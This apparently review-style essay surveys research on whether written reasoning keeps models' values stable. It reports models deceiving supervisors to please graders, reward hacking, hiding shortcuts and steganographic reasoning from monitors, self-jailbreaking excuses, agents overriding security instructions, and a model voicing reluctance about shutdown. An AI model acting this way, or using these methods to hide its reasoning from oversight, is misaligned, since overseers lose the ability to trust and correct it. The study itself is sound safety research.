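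Let R₁ be how often the first copy uses double quotation marks and R₂ how often the second does. The measure is

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive Δ means the model follows the grader more than the leadership. Giving the two opposing preferences matters because, in earlier trials that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues did this for four versions of o3 from successive points in its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before safety training. They tested three choices of coding style and paired the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model's choices grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users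 and the leadership, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to whatever they read.

Quotation marks have no moral importance, so the researchers also tested honesty with a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
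|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The late version kept its promise more often than the early version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it wasn't simply less honest. Its honesty had come to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded, which is a change in what the model favours. No test would reveal this change if the grader rewarded what the developers wanted.

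### What the o3 run means for the hypothesis

Throughout this training, o3 reasoned in tokens. In one transcript, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, considered what the grader would reward, and decided to use the forbidden tool. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The words "deception" and "promise" had kept their ordinary meanings, but the model still used the tool after writing them.

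This is the clearest evidence so far against the strong form of the hypothesis, that decoding to tokens is enough to hold a model's values in place. It also weakens the premise that ordinary meanings keep a model's judgements close to human ones, since the model didn't need a private word for "deception" to deceive. Some words changed meaning during the same stretch of training, but nothing suggests that this caused the change in values.

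Reasoning in words may still limit drift without preventing it, because the same rewards might have caused more drift in a model that reasoned in vectors. The earliest version that Højmark and colleagues tested had already been through some reinforcement learning, so they measured drift during that training, not the full distance from pretraining.

The result is also limited to one run of one model. The trend was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but weaker and less certain on two other sets of tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways, and later versions might be better at absorbing or recalling the documents. The researchers checked several such explanations and found none that accounted for the trend.

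They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where the models could earn rewards by editing the tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred way of writing loops rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. So the rewards themselves can produce this change, though much more in some models than in others.

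OpenAI found a matching change in what o3 wrote. Over the same training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also reasoned more about rewards and oversight, even on tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. But in a test of whether it would lie to a safety board, it behaved about as badly at the end of training as at the start. OpenAI also found no sign that the model had taken on the role of a villain. Its reasoning drifted toward working out what would score well, which fiction about evil machines rarely depicts.

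Later training changed the model's behaviour again. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the version from late in capabilities training misbehaved in 95.2% of runs, and the released o3 did so in 0.7%. The share of runs in which the model reasoned in writing about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model now behaves well for better reasons or has only stopped writing such thoughts down.

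## Can ordinary-looking text carry reasoning that its words do not express?

OpenAI couldn't tell whether o3 had stopped reasoning about its graders or had only stopped writing about them. This matters for the hypothesis because words can keep a model near human norms only if its reasoning depends on what they mean. A chain of thought could look like ordinary prose without expressing the reasoning that leads to the answer.

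A model might leave out its real reasons. It might hide a calculation in harmless-looking text, which is a form of steganography. It might also use words as filler, which gives it more room to compute regardless of what the words mean. Text can also pass on a trait to another model that trains on it, even if no sentence mentions the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

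Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google says the run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

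In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported a similar effect at OpenAI in 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

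If shortcuts became 26% more common, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, probably more briefly or in different words.

A KL penalty can also lead a model to write reasoning that doesn't match what it does. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks where cheating was possible. With a KL penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but they wrote in their reasoning that they were solving the problem.

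This may be because the penalty adds up token by token. If the reference model rarely reasons about cheating, 200 tokens of such reasoning might add 20 units. Writing normal reasoning and then cheating adds only about 6.9 units (ln 1,000) if the reference model does that one time in a thousand. Both routes earn the same reward, so training favours the one with normal-looking reasoning. The penalty still helped somewhat, since the models trained without it misbehaved more on other tests.

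### Hiding a calculation in other text

A model can take a shortcut out of habit, without any hidden reasoning. A long plan is harder to carry out without writing any of it down, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to write out intermediate results. If it could encode those results in text about another subject, it could reason at length without expressing that reasoning in the ordinary meanings of its words.

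*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) measured how easily models learn to hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It compared this with two simpler skills: hiding a message the model already has, and reasoning in a code that nobody would mistake for normal text. Earlier experiments had produced both skills by training models against a monitor. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), for example, models penalised for writing certain strings learned to use substitutes. That was a toy setting with a very simple monitor, and Schulz and colleagues note that the reasoning stayed legible.

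In the new experiments, a model answered an ordinary request while working through an unrelated puzzle. It had to record each intermediate result in its answer without the answer looking suspicious to a second model. The researchers turned off the normal chain of thought, so the model couldn't solve the puzzle there.

Given instructions and worked examples, several of eight leading models could hide a given message accurately and discreetly, but essentially none could hide a calculation. They usually got the first few results right and then did no better than guessing. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first steps internally and wrote them down without using the hidden results to continue.

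Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to hide messages almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training on hidden calculation, it got 69% of the intermediate results right, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on correct worked examples was more effective, but models that learned to hide a calculation needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did to hide messages, and several others never learned it within the limits of the experiment.

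The exception was a request whose answer normally contains many repetitive, arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the hidden puzzles while writing this kind of text, after seeing only instructions and examples, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the skill within about twenty steps of reinforcement learning when each intermediate result earned a reward. When only the final answer earned a reward, that model never did better than guessing, but a 397-billion-parameter model reached 100% within thirty steps. The larger model had been given a description of the code but discovered for itself that using the code helped.

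Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because the model has to read its last hidden result, work out the next one, hide it and write sensible text, all at the same time. Arbitrary choices make this easier because the model can pick any option without affecting the visible task. If this is right, ordinary prose restrains hidden reasoning somewhat, because most of its words are needed for the visible task. The restraint is weaker in agents' transcripts, which contain many choices that don't affect the task.

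The results should overstate what normal training would produce, because the researchers explicitly taught the models to hide their reasoning and used puzzles much simpler than planning a deception. However, they tested the strongest models only with instructions and examples. A leading model trained intensively to hide its reasoning might do much better, as the larger Qwen model did.

### How filler words help a model compute

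A model can benefit from writing words that are irrelevant to a problem, even if they contain no hidden code, because each extra token gives it another position at which to run all its layers. It could use a row of dots or a paragraph of pleasantries to work on different parts of the problem at the same time, then combine the results when it answers.

But filler can't replace a long written argument. However many dots a model writes, an unwritten line of thought still goes through each layer only once. In Sheffield and colleagues' formula, doubling the maximum text length adds only one operation per layer, which raises Gemma 3 1B's depth from 1,976 to 2,002.

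Whether filler helps therefore depends on the problem. Suppose a light is off, and each instruction in a list says to flip the switch or leave it. The order doesn't matter, so the model can count the flips in different parts of the list separately and add the counts. Suppose instead that a ball is under one of five cups, and each instruction rearranges the cups. Here the order matters, and a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow the ball through an arbitrarily long list without writing anything down.

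In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that transformers could learn to use dots for calculations that split into parallel parts, though this took training designed for the purpose. Whether a calculation could be split this way also mattered in the experiments of Schulz and colleagues. Leading models could nearly solve the light-switch puzzle without writing out any steps, so a correct answer was poor evidence of hidden reasoning in the text. The researchers therefore added the cup puzzle, but even that isn't conclusive for short lists, because combining ten rearrangements in pairs takes only four rounds, which may fit within a model's layers.

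For the hypothesis, filler is therefore much like extra layers, which help with quick judgements more than with long plans.

### Testing whether the meaning does the work

Paraphrasing can test whether a model depends on the ordinary meaning of its reasoning. Another model rewrites the chain of thought in different words, and the original model continues from the new version. If it still gets the right answer, the ordinary meaning was probably enough. Worse performance may mean that something in the exact wording mattered, or that the rewriting dropped a detail or added a mistake.

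*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) summarises earlier work suggesting that paraphrasing and monitoring can be effective against disguised reasoning. That work mostly concerned codes that researchers had taught to models or that emerged when they trained models against a monitor. It shows that paraphrasing can expose a code, but provides little evidence about how often ordinary reasoning contains one.

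Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that hidden content can survive a strong paraphraser if it doesn't depend on the wording. Paraphrasing removed much of it when the paraphraser was given the general strategy for hiding it. A model could therefore pass an ordinary paraphrase test while its text carried a hidden message.

Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the style of the text and changing its content. Schulz and colleagues altered one hidden result in the text of models that had learned to hide a calculation. After the first three or four steps, none recovered the correct value. Some carried the error forward and others lost track completely, so they had probably been using the text to calculate. The same test works on an ordinary chain of thought. If changing "102" to "112" doesn't affect what follows, the model probably wasn't relying on that number.

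In a pilot experiment, two open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Super and gpt-oss-120b, each answered 150 questions and were told not to use a word central to the question, such as "moles" in a chemistry problem. Nemotron used the word or a close synonym every time, while gpt-oss-120b avoided both on 14 questions.

The researcher then used a separate model to turn sentences into vectors and measured how far each sentence was in meaning from the forbidden concept, as one minus the cosine similarity. In the 14 cases that avoided the word, the closest sentences had an average distance of about 0.78, compared with about 0.90 for typical sentences that didn't mention the concept. The question accounted for around 90% of the variation in average distance, and the instruction for less than 1%.

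The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the closest sentence in a passage will nearly always be closer than a typical one. The vectors also came from the separate model, so they represent the text, not the reasoning model's hidden states. Still, forbidding irrelevant words produced no such dip, which suggests that the measure was detecting the concept. We should also expect this result, because a model can hardly solve a problem about moles without considering the amount of a substance.

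This is mildly reassuring, because when the models avoided a word, a reader could still find the subject in the surrounding sentences. But it also means that removing a word from a model's reasoning doesn't remove the thought, which fits Google's finding that the words for shortcuts became rarer but the shortcuts didn't.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In the standard subliminal learning experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student often starts to name owls as its favourite animal.

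Cloud and colleagues, who discovered this in 2025, found that it worked when teacher and student shared a base model and failed between models trained from different starting weights. Their theory explains why a shared start helps. In a simplified version, let θ₀ be the shared weights and d the small change that gave the teacher its preference, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + d. For an input x, let Jₓ describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jₓd. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

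Δθ = η Σₓ Jₓᵀ Jₓ d

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · Δθ = η Σₓ ‖Jₓ d‖²

This overlap can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any subject tends to move the student toward the teacher's weights. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the overlap could be positive or negative. Real students train only on sampled tokens, which are a noisy version of the teacher's outputs. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples, and this noise may help explain why.

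In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model it loves cats has nearly the same effect as adding one particular vector to its hidden states. This vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar vector and, with it, the preference for cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

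Different models represent cats by different vectors. In one test, vectors from a model called OLMo made another OLMo model's numbers easier to predict but made Qwen's harder to predict. The numbers therefore contain traces of how one network represents cats, rather than a general message about cats that any reader could learn.

A shared base model isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small teacher and student models that differed in their starting weights or their pretraining data. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison model trained on neutral numbers did, and the median increase in those cases. "Data" refers to the order of the training text for Pythia and to the text itself for OLMo.

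| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: share of runs | Pythia: median increase | OLMo: share of runs | OLMo: median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

The effect was much stronger between copies of the same model, but it persisted between different models. Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues kept only these frequencies, Pythia students still acquired between 40% and 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired between 5% and 36%.

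Tang and colleagues also tested a kind of training that resembles the last stage of DeepSeek-V4's, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Here the preference also passed between different models, and copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. Training on a few hundred texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of training on 20,000. Much of the signal came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even though the researchers had screened the text to exclude the animal.

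Decoding discards those probabilities. When the student gets only the tokens the teacher picked, it needs more training to acquire the teacher's preferences and usually has to be closely related to the teacher. So decoding makes it harder for preferences to pass between models, but doesn't prevent it.

### Why regularization can strengthen a hidden trait

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that regularization, which limits how much a student model changes in training, made the student more likely to pick up its teacher's preference. The students were trained on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when all its weights could change freely, and 87% of the time when training was restricted to a rank-1 adapter, which alters each weight matrix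 in only one direction. Penalties on large changes also strengthened the preference.

In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a student on ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers, selected because a teacher with the trait would favour the preferred ones. A stronger KL penalty toward the starting model increased the student's preference, while a weak one left no detectable effect.

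They suggest that regularization favours simple solutions, and that loving cats is a simple change that accounts for many small patterns in the data. This fits the findings of Blank and colleagues, since a single vector is a very simple change. A training method can therefore keep a model close to its starting point overall while making an unwanted preference stronger.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had argued that the effect depends on adapters of a certain size and disappears when all the weights can change. Feng and colleagues produced the effect without adapters by using far more data, and Tang and colleagues also observed it when all the weights could change. But Nief and colleagues' other main finding still suggests that the effect is fragile. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with its training system prompt,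 and in 12.9% without a system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, so they provide little evidence about values such as honesty. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the usual tests can't even distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that has acquired only the concept the teacher favours, since a student primed with the concept of owls might name them without preferring them.

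Still, the numbers in these experiments were ordinary tokens in an ordinary format, and they influenced the student's preferences in ways their meaning doesn't explain. A chain of thought seems even better suited to carrying such influence, because the same network writes and reads it. But in subliminal learning the student has to train on the text, and reading a few lists of numbers isn't enough. Reinforcement learning is closer to subliminal learning because it trains a model on its own successful attempts. A trait might therefore grow stronger through reasoning that never mentions it, but none of these studies tested that.

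### Hidden content in released models

Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has observed a production model hiding its reasoning in text about something else. That alone would be weak evidence, because a well-hidden calculation would be hard to notice, but leading models also mostly failed to hide reasoning this way even when researchers told them how.

Models do leave reasons out of their written reasoning without being prompted to. For example, planted information changed GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the model gave unrelated justifications for them. These omissions are much more common than secret codes, and paraphrasing can't detect them because the missing reasons aren't in the text.

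Nobody has seen coded reasoning, perhaps partly because current training rarely rewards it and models have little control over what they write in their chains of thought. Both of these conditions could change. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) says that Gemini models generally follow instructions about their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

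## Do values hold over a long chain of written reasoning?

A model's reasoning can drift within a single run even when its weights stay fixed. Everything the model has written becomes input for the next token, so one bad step changes the odds of what follows. The model may correct the mistake, as people often do in writing, or build on it. How well its values hold over a long chain therefore depends on how often it departs from them and how often it returns to them.

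### A small chance of departure and a chance of return

Suppose every step in a chain is either normal or departed, where a departed step argues for something the model was trained not to do. After a normal step, the next one is departed with probability a. After a departed step, the next one is normal with probability b. If sₜ is the chance that step t is departed, then

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ(1 − b) + (1 − sₜ)a

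The long-run share of departed steps is s = a/(a + b), the point at which departures and returns balance. The table uses a = 1% and a chain that starts out normal.

| Chance of return per step | Chance of being departed at step 20 | At step 200 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 1% | 16.6% | 49.1% | 50% |
| 0% | 18.2% | 86.6% | 100% |

After 20 steps, a chain that sometimes returns looks much like one that never does, so tests on short chains could miss the difference. Halving the chance of departure lowers the long-run share to about 5% in the first row and 33% in the second, but leaves it at 100% in the third.

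In a real chain, the chance of return may fall as a departure goes on, because each departed step adds to the text that the model continues from. An agent may also return too late to undo harm, such as when it deletes a customer's records at step 50 and returns at step 60. With a 1% chance of departure at each step, 87% of 200-step runs contain at least one departed step, whatever the chance of return.

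In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found a similar levelling-off in conversations. They measured how far several models' next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for staying on task. The distance settled within a band, and reminding the models of their goal lowered the level at which it settled, from 20.4 to 17.6 for one Llama model.

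Dongre and colleagues' main statistical test is weak because it looks for large distances followed by decreases, a pattern that random noise alone would produce. The conversations were also short, and the instructions concerned things like tone and format. The researchers themselves distinguish this kind of drift from a change in values.

### Longer reasoning can make a model more honest

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, tracked departures and returns on a question of values. In one of their dilemmas, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and telling the truth would cost the employee a raise. The model had to recommend honesty or deception, either immediately or after reasoning for up to 64 sentences.

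Models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but the amount of reasoning hardly mattered.

The researchers then stopped the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. They looked at cases where reasoning had changed the model's recommendation, with equal numbers of changes in each direction. Stretches of honest answers lasted longer than stretches of deceptive ones so, in the example's terms, the chance of return was higher than the chance of departure. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new chain or adding noise to the hidden states also reversed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones.

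The written arguments explain only part of this. When Gemini 3 Flash read another model's reasoning with the decision removed, it identified 97% of the chains that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception, about as good as guessing. Many chains read like balanced lists of pros and cons, so one that ended in deception could look like ordinary human advice throughout.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of the model's internal space, so almost any drift tends to end there. If so, a model reasoning in vectors might also tend toward honest answers, since the effect doesn't depend entirely on the meaning of the words. However, they tested only models that had been trained further after pretraining, so the honest default may not come from pretraining. They also measured what the models recommended, and a model might act differently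 when it has something at stake.

### Reasoning its way to a harmful answer

Harmful requests often produce the opposite result. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen3 models on harmful requests, with written reasoning turned on and off. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and answers that scored at least 3 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

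| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

Yan and colleagues call this reasoning-induced misalignment. They found that the models often gave reasons to confirm their first idea, used familiar shortcuts, or followed only part of an instruction. Starting the reasoning with a sentence that adopted one of these habits raised the rate of harmful answers by about 10% on average across eight models, compared with telling the models to avoid these habits.

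They also fine-tuned the eight models on worked maths solutions of similar length, some edited to contain these habits and others edited to remove them. Harmful answers increased in all eight models after training on solutions with the habits, but decreased in five after training on solutions without them. Long reasoning examples therefore didn't cause the harm by themselves. This experiment varied the training data, though, so it doesn't show what happens as a single chain gets longer.

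*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) examines how models use written reasoning to talk themselves into helping with harmful requests. One model, s1.1-7B, was asked for a strategy to steal shoppers' credit card details. It first wrote that card theft is a serious crime. It then wrote that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the request had mentioned no such purpose, and produced a plan.

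The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to a range of models trained to reason about subjects such as maths and code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before this training and to 60% to 95% after it. In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the model had first invented an excuse, so excuses explain only part of the increase. In more than 85% of the chains with an excuse, the model had also recognised that the request was harmful or illegal.

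These excuses are typical of human writing, and they don't seem to come from s1.1's thousand reasoning examples. Yong and Bach searched that data for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none. The model probably learned to make these excuses in pretraining or earlier fine-tuning. A measure of how closely its reasoning resembled human text would rate "maybe the user is a student researching this" as fairly normal, even though that sentence is where the model began to abandon a norm it was trained to follow.

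The excuses also affected what came next. In 102 cases, the researchers replaced an excuse with another sentence the model could have written at that point. They measured how far each version moved the hidden states along two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with seeing a request as harmful. The excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the replacements barely changed either. This supports the idea that writing a thought down brings up its usual associations, but here those associations were with legitimate research, and they made a harmful request look acceptable.

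Yong and Bach largely corrected this behaviour by adding just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to s1.1's training data. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its ability in maths and science. But about 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, so the model often began to justify a harmful request before refusing it.

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct mistakes partway through their reasoning. They wrote 800 examples in which a model starts to justify a harmful request, notices the mistake and refuses. In another 200, the model starts to refuse a harmless request, then corrects itself. Models trained on these examples became harder to manipulate and refused fewer harmless requests.

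Their evidence that small departures "snowball" is less convincing. In the chains they studied, average harm scores rose from below 1.5 in the early steps to above 4 near the end. But they had selected chains that began safely and ended in harmful answers, so the average was bound to rise. The average could also rise smoothly even if each chain changed suddenly, as long as the changes came at different points.

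### Is length itself the problem?

Shortening the reasoning can reduce harmful answers. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models to 1,024 tokens and then to progressively fewer. On direct harmful requests, harmful answers became steadily rarer as the limit fell and were rarest with no reasoning. On elaborate jailbreaks, shortening helped little until almost no reasoning remained. This could mean that departures from the model's values accumulate in longer chains, but a model with less room to reason may also be worse at working out a harmful answer.

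A chain's outcome is often settled early. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight models. They cut off each chain after its first 20%, had the model answer several times from that point, and found that it nearly always made the same choice between refusing and complying. About 74% of the apparent reversals in the text came when the choice was already nearly fixed. In the example's terms, the chances of departure and return both fall close to zero after the opening, so further length has little effect on the outcome.

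Turning reasoning on left the outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. When the outcome changed, three of the four models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. None of the models became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The opening sentence of a chain of reasoning can greatly affect whether a model complies with a request. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked at prompts for which different chains led to different outcomes. One prompt asked a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to explain identity theft. The model's answers averaged 0.98 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1 when its reasoning began by "trying to figure out" how someone might do this, and 0 when it began with "someone is asking me how".

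Both openings are normal English and mean almost the same thing, but the first may lead into solving the problem and the second into judging the person who asked. On a similar selection of prompts, gpt-oss-20b, which its developers had trained to reason about safety rules, settled on its answer more gradually.

Longer reasoning also affects what models say about their own survival, but the effect varies by model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), o3's share of safe answers to questions about survival rose from 72% to 76% with longer reasoning, while DeepSeek R1's stayed around 71% to 72%. With longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 more often expressed a wish to continue, in one case writing of "a deep reluctance" about no longer being able to interact. This sounds like an AI character in a novel, so the model may have been moving toward the fiction in its pretraining corpus.

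*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that alignment gets steadily worse as reasoning deepens in models including Claude Haiku 4.5. But some of its tests measure how well models solve logic problems with altered prompts, so they are better evidence of how easily a model is misled than of its values.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In the honesty dilemmas, the model has to compare an honest option with a deceptive one, so it considers both as it reasons. A harmful request gives the model a task to complete, so ordinary problem-solving leads toward compliance unless something interrupts it. Training also matters, since a few dozen examples of reasoning about safety were enough to make s1.1 refuse harmful requests.

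### Goals and personas over many steps

An agent's context contains its past actions as well as its thoughts, and mistakes in that context can lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a Gemma model carried out a long task more reliably when its context included only the most recent turns, which left out many of its earlier errors. That experiment measured accuracy, but goals can drift in a similar way.

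Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise a fund's profits while messages from stakeholders and the news pressed them to favour the environment. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while the newer models showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 steps for another ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited its drift and generally made it worse. Models that reasoned in writing resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

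An agent can therefore be very unlikely to depart from its goal but also unlikely to return once it has. A test that starts with a clean history measures only how likely it is to depart. Some of the agents that didn't return seemed to know the correct goal but kept the stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Unclear instructions may be part of the reason, since more explicit ones helped some models.

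Written reasoning helped in another of the researchers' experiments. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they told it to minimise emissions instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch goals without written reasoning, but usually switched with it.

An agent can stop following an instruction without abandoning its values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row. They told GPT-5 mini to skip a repeated security check so that the software would run faster, but placed comments in the code that argued for the check. By the ninth task, the model broke the instruction in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model drifted very little from the instruction. The growing context had moved the model toward a value it already seemed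 to hold. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes moved away from a value instead, giving up users' privacy when comments argued that complete data would be more useful.

A model's persona can drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions, and many drifted away from their usual assistant manner. Whether a model was built to reason didn't predict how much it drifted. A single reminder largely restored that manner, but condensing the earlier context didn't reliably do so. The drift was mainly in tone and in how the models described themselves, so it is weaker evidence about values.

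*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that in conversations about therapy or the nature of AI, three models' hidden states moved away from the region associated with their assistant character. All three models were writing ordinary tokens, so decoding didn't prevent this drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself.

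### What happens when the extra reasoning is in vectors?

None of these studies compares a written chain with an equally long chain of vectors, so they can't show whether decoding to tokens makes reasoning less likely to depart from its pretraining values or more likely to return to them. Such a comparison would also need to distinguish changes in values from malfunctions, such as the collapse of long soft-token chains.

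The closest evidence comes from recurrent-depth models, because researchers can change the number of loops without retraining them. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models and found that they gave fewer harmful answers as the number of loops increased. Harmful answers kept decreasing beyond the four loops used in training, even as the models became less accurate on other tests.

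Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in more detail in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. When they cut one Ouro model from four loops to two, its accuracy on school maths fell from 77.5% to 69.2%, while its rate of helping with harmful requests rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. Answer length doesn't explain the effect, because they also compared answers cut to equal length. After a single loop, a simple classifier could already identify harmful requests from the hidden states. The later loops seem to have turned that information into a refusal.

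In these experiments, more unwritten computation strengthened the trained norm. But Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* that jailbreaks can succeed more often at greater depths. The models still write a token after each set of loops, so neither result shows what would happen over hundreds of steps without writing a token.

The number of loops used in safety training may matter more than the amount of unwritten reasoning. After standard safety training, Huginn, another recurrent model, helped with up to 19.4% of harmful requests at some loop counts. When Azizi and colleagues varied the number of loops during that training, the rate stayed at or below 4% at every count from 1 to 32.
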